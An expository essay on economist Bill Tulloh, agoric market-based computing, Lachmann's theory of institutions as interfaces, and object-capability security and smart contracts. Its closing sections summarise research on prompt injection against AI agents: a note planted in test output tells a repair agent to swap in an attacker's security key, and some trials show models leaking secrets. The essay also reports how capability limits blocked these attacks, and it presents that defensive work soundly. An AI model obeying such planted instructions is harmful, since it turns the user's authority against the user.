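# Bill Tulloh on agoric systems and secure cooperation among AIs

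## Who Bill Tulloh is and what an agoric system is

Bill Tulloh is an economist whose work combines market theory and software design. He co-founded Agoric, a company that builds tools for smart contracts, which are agreements whose terms a program carries out. With the computer scientist Mark S. Miller, he has written on institutions, computer security and electronic rights. Much of this work grew out of the idea of an agoric system, a software system in which programs buy and sell resources and services from one another. "Agoric" comes from *agora*, the Greek word for a meeting place and market. Miller and other colleagues have since applied the idea to artificial intelligence, where the trading programs would be AI systems with different owners.

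### Career

Tulloh worked as a market manager at the American Information Exchange (AMiX), an online service whose users bought and sold information products and consulting work. In *What Agoric Learned from the American Information Exchange About Online Markets*, Chip Morningstar (2020) calls it "possibly the first smart-contracting system ever created". Morningstar led the engineers who built AMiX, and he later worked at Agoric, so he is not a neutral judge. But the dates support his claim, since work on AMiX began in the late 1980s, several years before Nick Szabo introduced the phrase "smart contract".

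Tulloh helped found the Agorics Project at George Mason University in Virginia. *High Tech Hayekians*, by Lavoie, Baetjer and Tulloh, dates the project's start to September 1989, when graduate students from the university's Artificial Intelligence Laboratory joined several economists at the Market Processes Center. Don Lavoie, the senior economist among the three, had taken a degree in computer science before his doctorate in economics. In 1985 he had published a revisionist history of the debate over whether a socialist planner could do without markets. Tulloh later helped him prepare a 1994 collection of essays by Ludwig Lachmann, an economist who wrote on how institutions help people to plan. Tulloh has been interested in Lachmann's life and work for 25 years, according to *Bill Tulloh*, a short biographical page from Liberty Fund.

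Agoric also lists him as a lead researcher on the Virus Safe Computing project at George Mason, and as a product manager and director of business development at software companies. He co-founded Agoric in 2018 with Miller, Dean Tribble and others.

### The knowledge problem

The economics behind the Agorics Project comes from F. A. Hayek, who developed it in the 1930s and 1940s as an argument against central planning. Every economy involves planning, but economies differ in who does it. Hayek held that no central office could do it all well, because the knowledge it would need is spread among many people. For example, a foreman knows which machine sticks in cold weather, and a shopkeeper knows that a regular customer is about to move away. Most of this knowledge is never written down, and much of it is out of date within days.

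Prices let people act on knowledge they do not have. In Hayek's example, tin becomes scarcer somewhere in the world and its price rises. Users of tin cut back and makers of substitutes expand. They all adjust their plans to the price, though hardly any of them know what happened to the supply. This is plan coordination, the fitting together of plans that people have made separately and with different knowledge.

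Property matters as much as prices here. Miller explained Hayek's point in an Epicenter Podcast interview that Agoric republished. People act in the same world at once while knowing little of each other's intentions, so one person's plan can easily wreck another's. If resources are divided among separate owners, each owner can make plans that rely on things nobody else may touch.

Hayek's critics have replied that better information technology weakens his case, since a planner with computers can gather and process far more information than one with paper. The counterargument is that computers also have to be coordinated, and the more of them there are, the larger that task becomes.

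### The 1988 agoric papers

Miller traces the idea to a conversation with K. Eric Drexler, the engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology. Miller was explaining encapsulation, the rule in object-oriented programming that one part of a program can't access another part's data directly and can only send it requests. Drexler remarked that this was like Hayek's account of why property rights are useful. They published three papers in 1988. The central one, *Markets and Computation*, retells the history of programming in Hayek's terms. It compares the first programs to Robinson Crusoe on his island, with nobody to interfere. As programs grew, one routine would change data that another relied on, causing errors. Programmers responded with encapsulation, which Miller and Drexler interpret as a reinvention of property.

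They had done so only for data. An operating system still allocated processor time and memory by general rules, like a central planner, without information about which task mattered most at a given moment. Miller and Drexler proposed to extend ownership to these resources. An agoric system in their sense rests on the encapsulation and communication of information, access and resources. This means that other programs can't read or tamper with a program's contents, the right to contact a program passes only by consent, and each program pays for the computing it uses. The owners of machines charge the programs that run on them. Those programs pass the cost on to whatever they serve, perhaps adding a royalty, and the final user pays for everything. If that user also owns the machine, the money returns to them, but the prices still show what each activity costs.

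CommerceNet cites a survey that traces auctions of computer time to 1968, when Ivan Sutherland auctioned slots on a shared computer. Sutherland's bidders were people, but Miller and Drexler wanted the programs themselves to bid.

This creates a problem, because a program has to be running to raise its bid, and it is bidding for the chance to run. Drexler and Miller (1988), in *Incentive Engineering for Computational Resource Management*, compare this to auctioning wake-up pills to a sleeping crowd. Their solution is to let bids rise automatically. A program can keep its bid fixed or place it on what they call an escalator, which raises the bid at a set rate for as long as the program waits. At the start of each time slice, the highest bidder gets the processor and pays the amount of the second-highest bid.

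In an invented example, a video call bids 9 units for every slice, and a photo-sorting program makes a fixed bid of 6. A backup program starts at 0 on an escalator that rises by 2 per slice.

| Slice | Video call | Photo sorter | Backup | Who runs | Price paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 6 | 0 | Video call | 6 |
| 2 | 9 | 6 | 2 | Video call | 6 |
| 3 | 9 | 6 | 4 | Video call | 6 |
| 4 | 9 | 6 | 6 | Video call | 6 |
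| 5 | 9 | 6 | 8 | Video call | 8 |
| 6 | 9 | 6 | 10 | Backup | 9 |

The backup runs in the sixth slice, although it began with nothing. The photo sorter does not run during the call, which is right if its owner values a slice at no more than 6. Once the call and the backup have finished, the photo sorter runs for free because no other program needs the processor.

If the winner paid its own bid, each program would try to guess its rivals' bids and go just above them. Charging the second-highest bid removes the reward for guessing, so the photo sorter gains nothing by misstating its value. If it bid 10 in the first slice, it would win a slice worth 6 to it at a price of 9. If it bid 5, it would not pay less when it won, and it would sometimes lose a slice it wanted.

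The escalator gives up some of this advantage because a rising bid reflects how long a program has waited rather than how much its work is worth. Drexler and Miller accept this because they intend their rules as a starting point, meant to keep programs running reliably and to generate prices that more sophisticated programs can then use. If every program follows the simplest rule and bids zero on the fastest escalator, the auction just gives each program its turn, as an ordinary scheduler would. It improves on this only when programs bid differently. If the price holds steady at P and a bid climbs by R per time slice, a program that keeps re-entering at zero gets roughly R/P of the processor's time. At a price of 100 and a climb of 5, that is about one slice in twenty.

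Prices also guide decisions outside the auction. A program can use the rent on memory to decide whether to store the answer to a common question or recompute it each time, without knowing who else wants the memory. Storing is cheaper when the rent is less than the cost of recomputing the answer for every request. With five requests an hour at a cost of 1 unit each, the program should keep the answer while the rent is below 5 units an hour and discard it when the rent goes higher.

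Storage was a harder problem than processor time. In Drexler and Miller's scheme, landlords rent out memory, programs charge a retainer to the programs that rely on them, and a program that cannot pay its rent loses its place. This clears out useless data even when it is spread across machines whose owners distrust each other, which older methods cannot do. But if several programs rely on the same service, each has a reason to let the others pay the retainer. Drexler and Miller tried to turn the retainer into an investment that later users of the service would repay, but then they needed a way to estimate that later use honestly. Miller said in the interview that the papers also assumed secure electronic money and very small payments without really exploring how to get them.

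Artificial intelligence plays a modest part in *Markets and Computation*. Miller and Drexler did not think an agoric system needed AI, though they expected such a system to speed AI's progress by paying people to put their knowledge into programs that work together. They also argued that a market can itself be intelligent, if intelligence means achieving a wide range of goals quickly and efficiently. Their example was human society, which achieves goals that no individual could and as a whole typically has no goals of its own. They saw no moral case for the freedom of simple programs, and thought it sensible to let programs make decisions about resources only if prices led the programs to serve the general interest.

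### What the George Mason group added

Miller and Drexler had applied economics to computer science, and the Agorics Project set out to do the reverse. "High-Tech Hayekians", published in the journal *Market Process* in 1990, introduced computer science to economists. Its subtitle, "Some Possible Research Topics in the Economics of Computation", presents it as a research agenda.

Lavoie, Howard Baetjer and Tulloh soon began writing about programming as well. A bibliography that Tulloh compiled for *Humane Economics* (edited by Jack High, 2006) lists three joint papers from 1991. "Coping with Complexity" and "Order in Complex Systems" compare object-oriented programming with the economists' critique of central planning. "Increased Productivity through Reuse" was for a workshop on software reuse, the practice of building new programs from existing parts. In 1993 the three wrote a report on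 component software with the economist Richard Langlois for the Patricia Seybold Group. These works covered how programmers already worked and how the software industry might change, and the auctions of 1988 do not appear in their titles.

Software reuse was a natural subject for economists because, as *Markets and Computation* had already argued, part of the obstacle is commercial. Sellers of software usually charge for each copy. Suppose a programmer wants to build a small tool on top of five large programs that cost 200 dollars each. Each program's owner will insist on something like the full price, because a buyer might want the tool only to get at that program. The tool then costs about 1,000 dollars before its author has earned anything. Charging for each use removes the difficulty, since occasional users pay only for occasional use. Miller and Drexler thought that charging for each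 copy might have held back reuse more than any technical hurdle.

Tulloh's own contribution to these ideas is hard to isolate. Hayek identified the knowledge problem, Drexler contributed the comparison between encapsulation and property, and Miller and Drexler devised the agoric system and its auctions. Lavoie, Baetjer and Tulloh worked together on object-oriented programming and reuse. Tulloh continued to write with co-authors, and Miller is the first author of both papers listed in Agoric's *Bill Tulloh Papers*.

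### The cost of pricing computations

The obvious objection to an agoric system is that trading takes work. If recording one payment takes a thousand machine instructions, the bookkeeping is a hundred times the work of a ten-instruction routine, but a negligible millionth of the work of a billion-instruction routine. Bargaining takes even more work.

Miller and Drexler raised the point themselves, citing a question the economist Ronald Coase asked in 1937: if markets work so well, why do firms exist? Coase answered that using a market has costs. Inside a firm, workers follow instructions without negotiating a price for each task. Miller and Drexler expected programs to organize in the same way, forming "islands of central direction in a sea of trade". Small objects would group into "firms" that share income by simple rules and do not trade internally. Somewhat larger ones would keep accounts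 to guide planning, but would not haggle. Only large programs would bargain seriously.

They also described ways to reduce the overhead of accounting. One, which they credit to Terry Stanley, is to keep only rough statistics during the working day, with no accounts. At night, when the processor is idle, the system replays the day's work with full accounting and daytime prices, and uses the results to choose better methods for the next day. The processor auction takes fairly little computation. The time to place a bid grows only with the logarithm of the number of bids on an escalator, and the time to find the winner grows in proportion to the number of escalators.

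A related doubt is whether programs are clever enough to trade at all, and Miller and Drexler had some evidence that they are. In laboratory auctions, people who could only bid and accept, and who knew nothing of each other's preferences, still quickly arrived at the prices that are best in theory. Spencer Star had run similar auctions among programs with simple decision rules and found comparable efficiency. But these were small, tidy markets in a single kind of token, very different from the open systems the 1988 papers describe.

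The reply on costs is sound, but it narrows the claim a good deal. It defends trade between large programs with different owners but gives up the case for markets in most of what happens inside each program. It is also hard to test. Miller and Drexler explained the absence of agoric systems in 1988 partly by saying that existing systems were still too small to need them, but one can say that of any system that works without a market. They gave no size threshold that would settle the matter. Drexler and Miller called the right minimum scale for renting memory an open question, to be settled by success in the market.

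## Institutions as interfaces between people's plans

The 1988 agoric papers used economics to improve software, and Tulloh and Miller later used ideas from software to explain economic institutions. In *Institutions as Abstraction Boundaries* (2006), they argue that economists in Hayek's tradition had studied prices and general rules but had largely neglected the everyday institutions that people plan around, such as store fronts, standardized contracts and particular markets. They think these institutions work like the interfaces between parts of a program. They develop the argument in *The Coherence and Flexibility of the Institutional Order*, a later paper whose newest references are from 2016. Both papers start from the work of Ludwig Lachmann, the economist whose essays Tulloh had helped Lavoie collect.

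### Lachmann's problem

Lachmann (1906–1990) left Germany in 1933 and studied at the London School of Economics, where Hayek was teaching. He took up Hayek's question of how people who know different things fit their plans together. In *Lachmann was a Hayekian* (Liberty Matters, 2018), a post in a Liberty Fund online exchange, Tulloh explains how they differed. Hayek stressed that each person holds only some of the relevant knowledge, while Lachmann stressed that nobody knows the future. Two shopkeepers with the same information can still order different numbers of coats because they expect different winters, and at least one of them will be wrong.

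Lachmann's answer was that institutions make other people's actions easier to predict. Someone who posts a letter relies on the work of many strangers, but needs to know only when the mail goes out and roughly when it will arrive, not how the sorting office works. Thousands of people can plan around the post office without knowing anything about each other.

But institutions also have to change. If the post office altered its service every week, nobody could plan around it. If it never changed, it would still be delivering by horse. Lachmann addressed this in *The Legacy of Max Weber* (1970) by separating fundamental institutions from secondary ones. Fundamental institutions are the rules of property and contract, which he considered almost immutable. Secondary institutions, such as banks and post offices, develop as people trade and deal with one another, and they change often. He then gave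 four devices that reconcile stability with change:

- People have wide freedom of contract, so they can often create and alter secondary institutions.
- The fundamental institutions stay fixed, which makes it safe for the secondary ones to change.
- People widen an existing institution so that it serves new interests without upsetting the plans that already rely on it.
- Society forbids changes that threaten to upset the social order.

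Tulloh and Miller regard these as clues rather than a unified theory. They wanted to know how an institution can change without upsetting the people who depend on it, and they thought programmers had largely worked that out.

### The programmers' answer

A program is a plan for a computer to carry out. Its author has to make assumptions about how other programs will behave, much as a shopkeeper does about suppliers. When programs by different authors run together, their assumptions can conflict, causing a bug that may then break the assumptions behind other programs. Tulloh and Miller compare this to the failure of people's plans and describe four steps programmers take to make such conflicts less likely.

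Decomposition divides a large task into smaller ones. Economists know the idea mainly from Herbert Simon's story of two watchmakers, Hora and Tempus, who make watches of about a thousand parts and are often interrupted by customers. Tempus builds each watch piece by piece, and an unfinished watch falls apart whenever he puts it down. Hora builds stable units of ten parts, joins ten of these into a larger unit, and makes a watch from ten larger units. An interruption makes him lose only the unit he is working on. If the chance of an interruption is 1 in 100 for each part, Tempus will finish a watch about once in 23,000 attempts, while Hora will complete a unit about nine times in ten. On average, Tempus has to fit a piece about 2.3 million times to finish one watch, and Hora fewer than 1,200 times.

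Hora's method is an example of modularity, which means building a thing from units that interact little with each other. Tulloh and Miller agree that modularity protects against disturbance, but they think it is not enough, because it explains how to take a complex thing apart and not how to put the parts together in new ways. Hora makes the same watch every day, and each of his units has one place in it. Early programmers who relied on decomposition alone wrote similar modules. Each did one job for one user, so the modules were hard to combine into other programs or adapt when requirements changed.

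After the work is divided, the second step, encapsulation, settles who may use what by keeping each part's data private. Tulloh and Miller compare decomposition to the division of labor and, like the 1988 papers, compare encapsulation to private property.

Tulloh and Miller think abstraction is the step economists missed. It concerns the interface, which is the description of a service that both its users and its provider rely on. A good interface serves users with different purposes, which programmers call reuse, and lets providers supply the service by different methods, which programmers call polymorphism. To do both, it has to leave out those purposes and methods. Tulloh and Miller call such an interface an abstraction boundary.

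IBM's experience in the 1960s helps explain why programmers came to value deliberately hiding information, which economists usually treat as a hazard. Fred Brooks, who managed the company's huge operating-system project, wanted every programmer to have a workbook documenting the whole system. Within six months the workbook was about five feet thick. In 1972 the computer scientist David Parnas argued that each module should instead hide its internal details so that nobody else comes to depend on them. Other programmers then have to worry only about changes to the interface.

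Composition, the last step, joins the parts into a working whole. Its counterpart is plan coordination, which Tulloh and Miller describe as "never perfect, but always adaptive".

Tulloh and Miller use the same ideas to explain how institutions widen. Programmers can extend an interface by creating a subtype, which does everything the original did and more, so anyone who relied on the original can use the subtype instead. For example, a post office that introduces registered mail widens its service in this way, because ordinary letters go out as before. If it began to demand identification from everyone who posted a letter, it would break the old interface and some existing plans would fail. Tulloh and Miller offer no programming counterpart for Lachmann's fourth device, the ban on dangerous changes. Somebody must have the power to impose such a ban, and they do not discuss who should have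 it.

### Claire, Paul and the post office

Tulloh worked through an example in *Lachmann on Fundamental and Secondary Institutions*, another of his posts in the 2018 exchange. Claire wants to send her mother a birthday card and can't deliver it herself. Paul happens to specialize in delivering birthday cards from Claire to Claire's mother. If they meet, both plans succeed. But the arrangement is brittle, because Paul couldn't help Claire if she wanted to send a card to her sister, or if he delivered only to Alice's mother.

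A post office replaces this arrangement with an interface whose general terms are sender, envelope and address. It will take any letter from anyone to any address. Claire can now write to her sister, or to a landlord she has never met. People can also use the interface for plans that nobody had thought of when the post office opened.

Tulloh and Miller describe an abstraction boundary as separating why, what and how. Claire's "why" is her mother's birthday, which the post office doesn't need to know about. The "what" is the delivery of an envelope to an address, which both sides rely on. The "how" is up to the post office, which can send the letter by van, train or plane and switch between them without telling Claire. As long as the "what" stays the same, Claire can change her reasons for writing and the post office can change its methods without disrupting each other's plans.

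The separation also makes competition possible. Claire's plan depends on delivery, not on any particular carrier, so a courier that accepts the same envelope and address can replace the post office. Paul would be much harder to replace, because a rival would need to know about Claire, her mother and the birthday. A carrier can also adopt a cheaper method without consulting its customers.

In *Some Final Thoughts on Secondary Institutions*, Tulloh describes a trade-off in how much an interface should reveal. People need some knowledge of each other's actions to coordinate, but a plan that relies on detailed knowledge will work in fewer circumstances. Suppose Claire notices that the mail van passes her house at 4:10 and starts handing her letters to the driver. She saves a walk to the mailbox, but her plan fails if the van changes its route. If she had relied on the collection times on the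 mailbox, the new route would not have affected her. Tulloh thinks a good interface balances the two needs, though he gives no rule for finding the balance.

### Why Tulloh rejects "rules of the game"

Scholars commonly describe institutions as "rules of the game". Peter Lewin, an economist at the University of Texas at Dallas who had studied under Lachmann, did so in the essay that opened the exchange. In *Ludwig Lachmann*, Lewin (2018) compared entrepreneurs to football teams. Only one can win, so most of their plans fail, but the losers accept defeat peacefully because everyone knows the rules. In his view, stable rules make it possible to live with so much uncertainty in business.

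Tulloh replied in *Demystifying Lachmann* that the phrase might fit fundamental institutions but does not fit secondary ones. Lewin didn't see why, and asked whether particular institutions might simply define how the general rules apply.

Tulloh answered by distinguishing layers from boundaries. A programming language is a layer that hides the details of the physical machine, so programmers can reason about everything in a program by the same logic. Property and contract do something similar for people because, like the rules of a game, they apply to everyone whatever their circumstances. A boundary runs between two parties within a layer, such as Claire and the post office, and connects one party's ends with means the other controls. Tulloh admits that one could speak of "the game of posting a letter", but he thinks this obscures how the interface lets people with different plans deal with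 each other.

He also thinks the phrase is misleading about where secondary institutions come from. Players usually find the rules of a game already in place, but entrepreneurs and their customers create secondary institutions as they trade. The 2006 essay calls this drawing and redrawing of boundaries a neglected part of the market process.

This answers only part of Lewin's question. A standardized contract, one of Tulloh and Miller's own examples, is a set of rules as well as an interface, and someone who breaks it can end up in court. So the two descriptions are compatible, but only Tulloh's explains how both parties can change so much of what they do while the contract between them stays the same.

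### Where the analogy is weak

The analogy explains changes behind a fixed interface better than changes to the interface itself. Lachmann compared the institutional order to an array of hinges, which stay in place while the parts around them move. Tulloh and Miller interpret both the hinges and secondary institutions as abstraction boundaries, but Lachmann held that secondary institutions change frequently. Widening accounts for some of that change, but not for an institution closing or starting to demand something new, which are the changes that upset people's plans most. Programmers often handle such changes by running the old and new versions side by side for a while, and central banks do much the same when they accept old banknotes for some months after issuing new ones. Tulloh recognized the difficulty in *Demystifying Lachmann*, writing that blockchains, which are ledgers that many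 computers maintain jointly, had prompted rapid experiments with new secondary institutions and raised questions about their long-term coherence.

People also reinterpret rules. Mario Rizzo, an economist at New York University who took part in the exchange, gave an example from the traditional law of negligence. If A carelessly injures B, A is liable. If B was careless too, A is not liable. But if A had the last clear chance to prevent the accident, A is liable after all. Rizzo argued that none of these rules settles every case, but that the order in which they come up stays fairly fixed. Tulloh accepted this as an account of the legal order, which always has some rule for a new case. He followed Lachmann in thinking that other institutions were different.

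But people argue about the meaning of those institutions too. Insurers and their customers often dispute what a standard policy covers. The economic historian Deirdre McCloskey objects to treating institutions as rigid rules that everyone knows, and calls law a conversation. Tulloh has his own reason to take this objection seriously, because he emphasizes Lachmann's view that people differ in how they interpret the past as well as in what they expect of the future. If Claire and the post office understand "delivery" differently, they don't really agree on what the post office is supposed to do.

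Interfaces can also fail to hide what lies behind them. Programmers call this a leaky abstraction. Lachmann gave an example in 1950, before the term existed. People who post letters normally pay no attention to the wages or grievances of postal workers. A general strike would show them that their plans had depended on those things.

An interface can also leave out something its users need. According to *Seeing Like a Data Structure*, an essay on software and society, abstract representations necessarily omit important detail and context, and large-scale ones have left ordinary people worse off. The post office's interface requires an address, so it fails anyone who doesn't have one. Tulloh and Miller partly answer this objection by pointing out that mathematicians neglect inessential detail, while programmers only hide it and keep it for purposes where it matters. That is a fair defense of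 hiding the sorting office's methods from Claire, but it doesn't help the person without an address, whose situation was never part of the interface.

The case for competition assumes that somebody else can offer the same service. Post offices and railways, two of Lachmann's favorite examples, were often state monopolies in his lifetime. A monopolist can still improve its methods behind the interface, but it has less reason to, because its customers can't leave. It can also change the interface without anyone else's agreement. In 2018, Tulloh updated Lachmann's examples to sending a text, waiting for an Uber and spending a bitcoin. Phone companies share a standard for text messages, so people can switch companies and still text the same friends. Uber controls its own app, so a driver or passenger who dislikes new terms has to accept them or go elsewhere. Users are safer when no single provider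 controls the interface, but abstraction alone doesn't prevent one from doing so.

### Lewin's reply and later interest

In *Tulloh on Expectations and Institutions*, Lewin called the example of Claire's card very helpful and wrote that Lachmann would be delighted with this line of work. He also thought such discussions needed many more examples. He was right to ask for them, because the post office is an easy case for the analogy, since delivering a letter is easy to specify. Schools and hospitals would be harder tests because people disagree about what service they should provide.

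Lewin doubted that Lachmann's theory of institutions would attract much more attention, because Austrian-school economists mostly look to Hayek on that subject. He was also puzzled that Lachmann's essays on institutions in the Weber book never mention Hayek, and he had heard from two sources that Lachmann did not care for Hayek's later work on institutions. Tulloh and Miller acknowledge that the two men drifted apart in the 1950s. They argue that the theories fit together anyway, though Lachmann may not have welcomed this reconstruction. In their view, Hayek explains why people need protected areas in which to make their own plans, and Lachmann explains how those areas connect.

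Lewin's forecast has mostly held. IDEAS, a database of economics research, lists only one work that cites *Institutions as abstraction boundaries*, though its automated count may well miss others. That work is *Explaining institutional technology*, by Potts, Dopfer and Tulloh (2025), and Tulloh also co-wrote the essay it cites. It appeared in the *European Economic Review*, a general economics journal read well beyond the Austrian school.

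There is also some new work on Lachmann's theory itself. Gauderie (2026), in *Praxeological Institutionalism*, still describes it as an uncommon topic among Austrian economists, but he develops it at length and cites a 2025 restatement by Adem Levent. Gauderie treats institutions as devices that save people the effort of acquiring knowledge. In his example, a visitor to Paris has to meet an American without being able to contact her. The visitor goes to the Eiffel Tower, expecting her to think of it too. Like Claire and the post office, the two coordinate while knowing very little about each other. Gauderie adds that the choice would be much less obvious if she came from a tribe with no contact with the modern world, because she might never have heard of the tower.

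## Limiting what programs can do and letting strangers trade

Claire can ignore how the post office moves her letters partly because its staff have no key to her house. Most software runs without that kind of limit. *The Structure of Authority* (Miller, Tulloh and Shapiro, 2005) uses the card game Solitaire as an example. Solitaire needs to draw in its own window, receive the player's clicks and write the score to one file. If it could do nothing else, a corrupted copy might spoil the game or record a false score. But the usual operating systems run Solitaire with all of the user's authority, which means everything the user could cause to happen, directly or through other programs. A corrupted copy could therefore delete the user's files, search their email and install a back door.

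Miller, Tulloh and Shapiro want software to follow the principle of least authority, which says each component should hold only the authority its task needs. Existing ways of restricting programs did this badly. Applets, small programs that ran inside a web page, had almost no authority, so a Solitaire applet couldn't save a score. A sandbox gives a program a fixed list of permissions when it starts, but nobody knows at that point which file the user will choose. Some sandboxes let the user add permissions later, but then the user has to answer a stream of security dialogs.

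### Two ways to copy a file

How much authority a program needs depends on how users tell it what to work on. Unix, a family of operating systems, has two commands that can copy a file. A user who types `cp foo.txt bar.txt` gives the cp program two file names. The program has to find and open the files itself, so it must be able to open any file the user might name. With `cat < foo.txt > bar.txt`, the shell, which interprets typed commands, opens both files and passes the open files to cat. The cat program then needs only the right to read one file and write to the other.

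In practice, Unix runs both cp and cat with all of the user's authority, but only cp would stop working without access to the rest of the user's files.

An open file passed to cat works much like an object capability, an unforgeable reference that both names a thing and gives the right to use it. In a language built on object capabilities, such as E, which Miller helped create, an object can affect only the things it holds references to. It may start with some references, and it gets others by creating new objects or by receiving a reference from an object that already has one. If an address book and a network connection aren't linked, only a component with access to both can connect them. A programmer can therefore work out what a component might do by looking at the references it could obtain.

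### Why permissions depend on the request

A spreadsheet program may need to edit a budget at ten o'clock and a guest list at eleven. An administrator who sets its permissions in advance has to allow for every file that anyone might want to edit. Miller, Tulloh and Shapiro argue that the least authority a program needs can be known only when someone makes a request. This is Hayek's knowledge problem applied to permissions, since no central office knows the duties of every component. Whoever makes a request knows what it is for and has to identify the file anyway. If identifying the file also grants access to it, the program gets the right permission with the request.

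The three authors describe two working systems that do this. Polaris, an experimental prototype from HP Labs, runs an ordinary Windows program in a separate account with almost no authority. When the user double-clicks a spreadsheet, Polaris gives Excel access to that one file. Polaris users regularly ran spreadsheets with macros switched on, which is normally risky because a macro can do anything the spreadsheet program can. CapDesk, a desktop written in E, limits programs designed to run under it in the same way.

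The same principle applies at four levels. A company gives each employee access to the files their job requires. The employee's desktop gives each program part of that access, the program divides its share among its modules, and each module divides its share among individual objects. An email program's encryption library, for example, does not need to read the address book. Miller, Tulloh and Shapiro argue that the reductions in what an attacker can reach multiply across levels. If each level removed half, a sixteenth would remain after all four. That figure is only an illustration, since they did not know how to measure the effect.

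The multiplication also fails if an attacker can skip levels. Every system has a core that "everything in that system is necessarily vulnerable to". In a company's computer system, the core includes the administrators and the central part of the operating system. On a desktop running CapDesk, it includes CapDesk itself, which must hold all the user's authority to hand it out. The evidence in 2005 was thin because it came from prototypes. Reviewers had examined the security of a web browser that ran under CapDesk, but only as a proof of concept.

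### Money made of references

Limiting authority stops a stranger's program from doing much harm, but trade also requires each side to give something up. In *Distributed Electronic Rights in JavaScript* (2013), Miller, Van Cutsem and Tulloh show how to build money and contracts from object capabilities. A plain reference can't serve as money because Alice keeps her own copy when she gives one to Bob, and Bob won't consider himself paid while Alice can still spend the same dollar.

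Their solution is a mint, a 20-line program that creates purses for one currency. Each purse protects its balance and offers three operations: reporting the balance, making a new empty purse, and accepting a deposit from another purse. Only someone who holds the mint can create a purse with new money in it.

Suppose Alice has money at a bank that runs the mint, and she wants to buy something from Bob for 10 dollars. She makes an empty purse, moves 10 dollars into it and sends Bob a reference to it. Bob can't tell whether the purse is genuine or whether Alice is about to empty it, so he asks the bank to deposit 10 dollars from it into his own purse. The bank checks that the payment purse belongs to the right currency and holds enough money. Then it lowers that purse's balance and raises the balance of Bob's in a single step that nothing can interrupt. If a check fails, neither balance changes.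 Once the bank confirms the deposit, Bob knows the 10 dollars are his alone. But Alice has paid first and has to trust Bob to deliver what she bought.

### An exchange in which both sides deliver or neither does

The escrow contract, another 22 lines, removes that risk when both sides are trading electronic rights. In the paper's example, Alice wants to buy 7 of Bob's shares for 10 dollars. The shares come from a stock issuer that runs the same mint program as the bank. Suppose Alice starts with 100 dollars and Bob with 20 shares. Each puts the assets for this trade into a separate purse and gives the escrow program access only to that purse. A dishonest escrow program could therefore steal Alice's 10 dollars but not the other 90.

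The program first moves the 10 dollars and the 7 shares into escrow purses that neither party controls. If both deposits succeed, it pays the dollars to Bob and the shares to Alice. If either fails, it returns whatever it has collected.

| Stage | Alice | In escrow | Bob |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 100 dollars | Nothing | 20 shares |
| After both deposits | 90 dollars | 10 dollars, 7 shares | 13 shares |
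| If the exchange succeeds | 90 dollars, 7 shares | Nothing | 10 dollars, 13 shares |
| If the exchange fails | 100 dollars | Nothing | 20 shares |

If Bob had set aside only 5 shares, the deposit of 7 would fail and Alice would get her 10 dollars back. Either can also cancel if the other takes too long. The program ensures that a cancellation signal can only make the trade fail, not complete it. Otherwise Alice could get the shares without paying by sending a false cancellation signal.

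The escrow program starts without any information about the bank, so it must also create the escrow purses carefully. If it used Alice's purse to make the escrow purse for the dollars, a dishonest Alice could supply a fake one that acknowledges deposits without receiving any money. If it used Bob's purse, Bob could supply one that lets him take the money. The program therefore checks that both purses use the same purse-making function, which is true only if they hold the same currency at the same bank.

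Alice and Bob can trade without trusting each other, but they must trust the bank, the stock issuer and whoever runs the escrow program. To run the escrow program, Miller and colleagues propose a general contract host, which will run any contract the parties agree on. Bob sends the host the contract's code and receives a token for each side. He passes one to Alice, who presents it to the host with the code she expects and the side she plans to play. If either doesn't match, the host refuses her token, so Bob can't trick her into a different contract. Any host that runs code honestly will do, even if it doesn't specialize in their kind of deal.

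In 2013, the software meant to preserve purses and contracts through a server crash was planned but did not yet exist. Miller later became chief scientist at Agoric, whose smart-contract platform also uses JavaScript and keeps many of the paper's main abstractions.

AI agents with different owners could trade through the same contract, because it doesn't depend on either side being trustworthy. But the contract covers only assets that a program can hold and count. If one agent sells another a market forecast, the escrow program can hold the payment but can't check whether the forecast is any good.

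### Object capabilities and AI agents

An AI agent is a language model that acts through tools, for example by editing files or visiting websites. Agents make the Solitaire problem worse because an attacker can sometimes misdirect one without corrupting the program, by planting instructions in a file or web page that the agent will read. This is called prompt injection. Like cp, the agent then holds the user's authority while somebody else supplies the names of the things it acts on.

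In *Authority Is Not a String*, Bouras, Dai and Mechtaev (2026) test a defense called CapScope on agents that repair software. In their example, an agent runs a project's tests, and the output contains a planted note asking it to replace a security key with one the attacker knows. CapScope limits what each agent can do instead of trying to recognize the note as an attack. Before the agents read any of the project's files, a separate call to a language model uses the user's request and the list of file names to predict which files and commands the job will need. The surrounding software fixes these as the upper limit for the whole task, and each agent receives only some of them. A different agent edits the program, and the one that runs the tests isn't allowed to, so it can't replace the key when it reads the planted note.

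Bouras and colleagues compared CapScope with three other ways of setting permissions, using 75 runs for each.

| Permissions | Attack carried out | Bug repaired | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of the user's authority | 47 of 75 | 72 of 75 | 145 seconds |
| A fixed list of banned actions | 46 of 75 | 70 of 75 | 140 seconds |
| One policy per task, shared by all agents | 33 of 75 | 68 of 75 | 194 seconds |
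| CapScope | 3 of 75 | 68 of 75 | 316 seconds |

The fixed list hardly helped, because the planted actions looked like ordinary programming work. The task-specific policy still had to let every agent edit the program because one of them needed to. Under CapScope, the model still attempted the planted action in 34 runs, so the improvement came from limiting its authority, not from better judgment. Runs under CapScope took longer, partly because blocked agents often kept trying. The test covered only five short Python repairs and one model.

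Bouras and colleagues point out that CapScope is not an object-capability system, although it uses the word "capability". The agent still refers to files by name, as cp does, and the surrounding software checks each name against a table. CapScope also has to predict what a task will need, which Miller, Tulloh and Shapiro thought nobody could do well. The results give that view some support. In two of the seven failed repairs, the prediction left out a permission the job required. Bouras and colleagues trace the successful attacks to permissions that were too broad or that the planted text had influenced.

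*Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (Odersky, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses real object capabilities. In its system, TACIT, the agent writes short programs in a restricted form of Scala instead of calling tools directly. The compiler rejects any program that tries to use a capability it doesn't have. Secret data arrives in a sealed wrapper. The agent can ask for a computation on the contents only if it has no side effects, such as writing a file or sending a message, and the result stays in the wrapper.

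They ran 131 trials with each of two models. Some trials contained planted instructions, and in others the user asked for secrets directly or under a false pretext. With the wrapper, neither model leaked anything. Without it, Claude Sonnet 4.6 kept the secrets in 98.5 percent of trials and MiniMax M2.5 in 91.6 percent. In the 11 trials where the user was the attacker, MiniMax without the wrapper leaked secrets in 8. The restrictions had little effect on ordinary work. Three models did slightly better on simulated customer service than they did with normal tools, while the one model tested on software repair solved 41.7 percent of problems instead of 43.3 percent.

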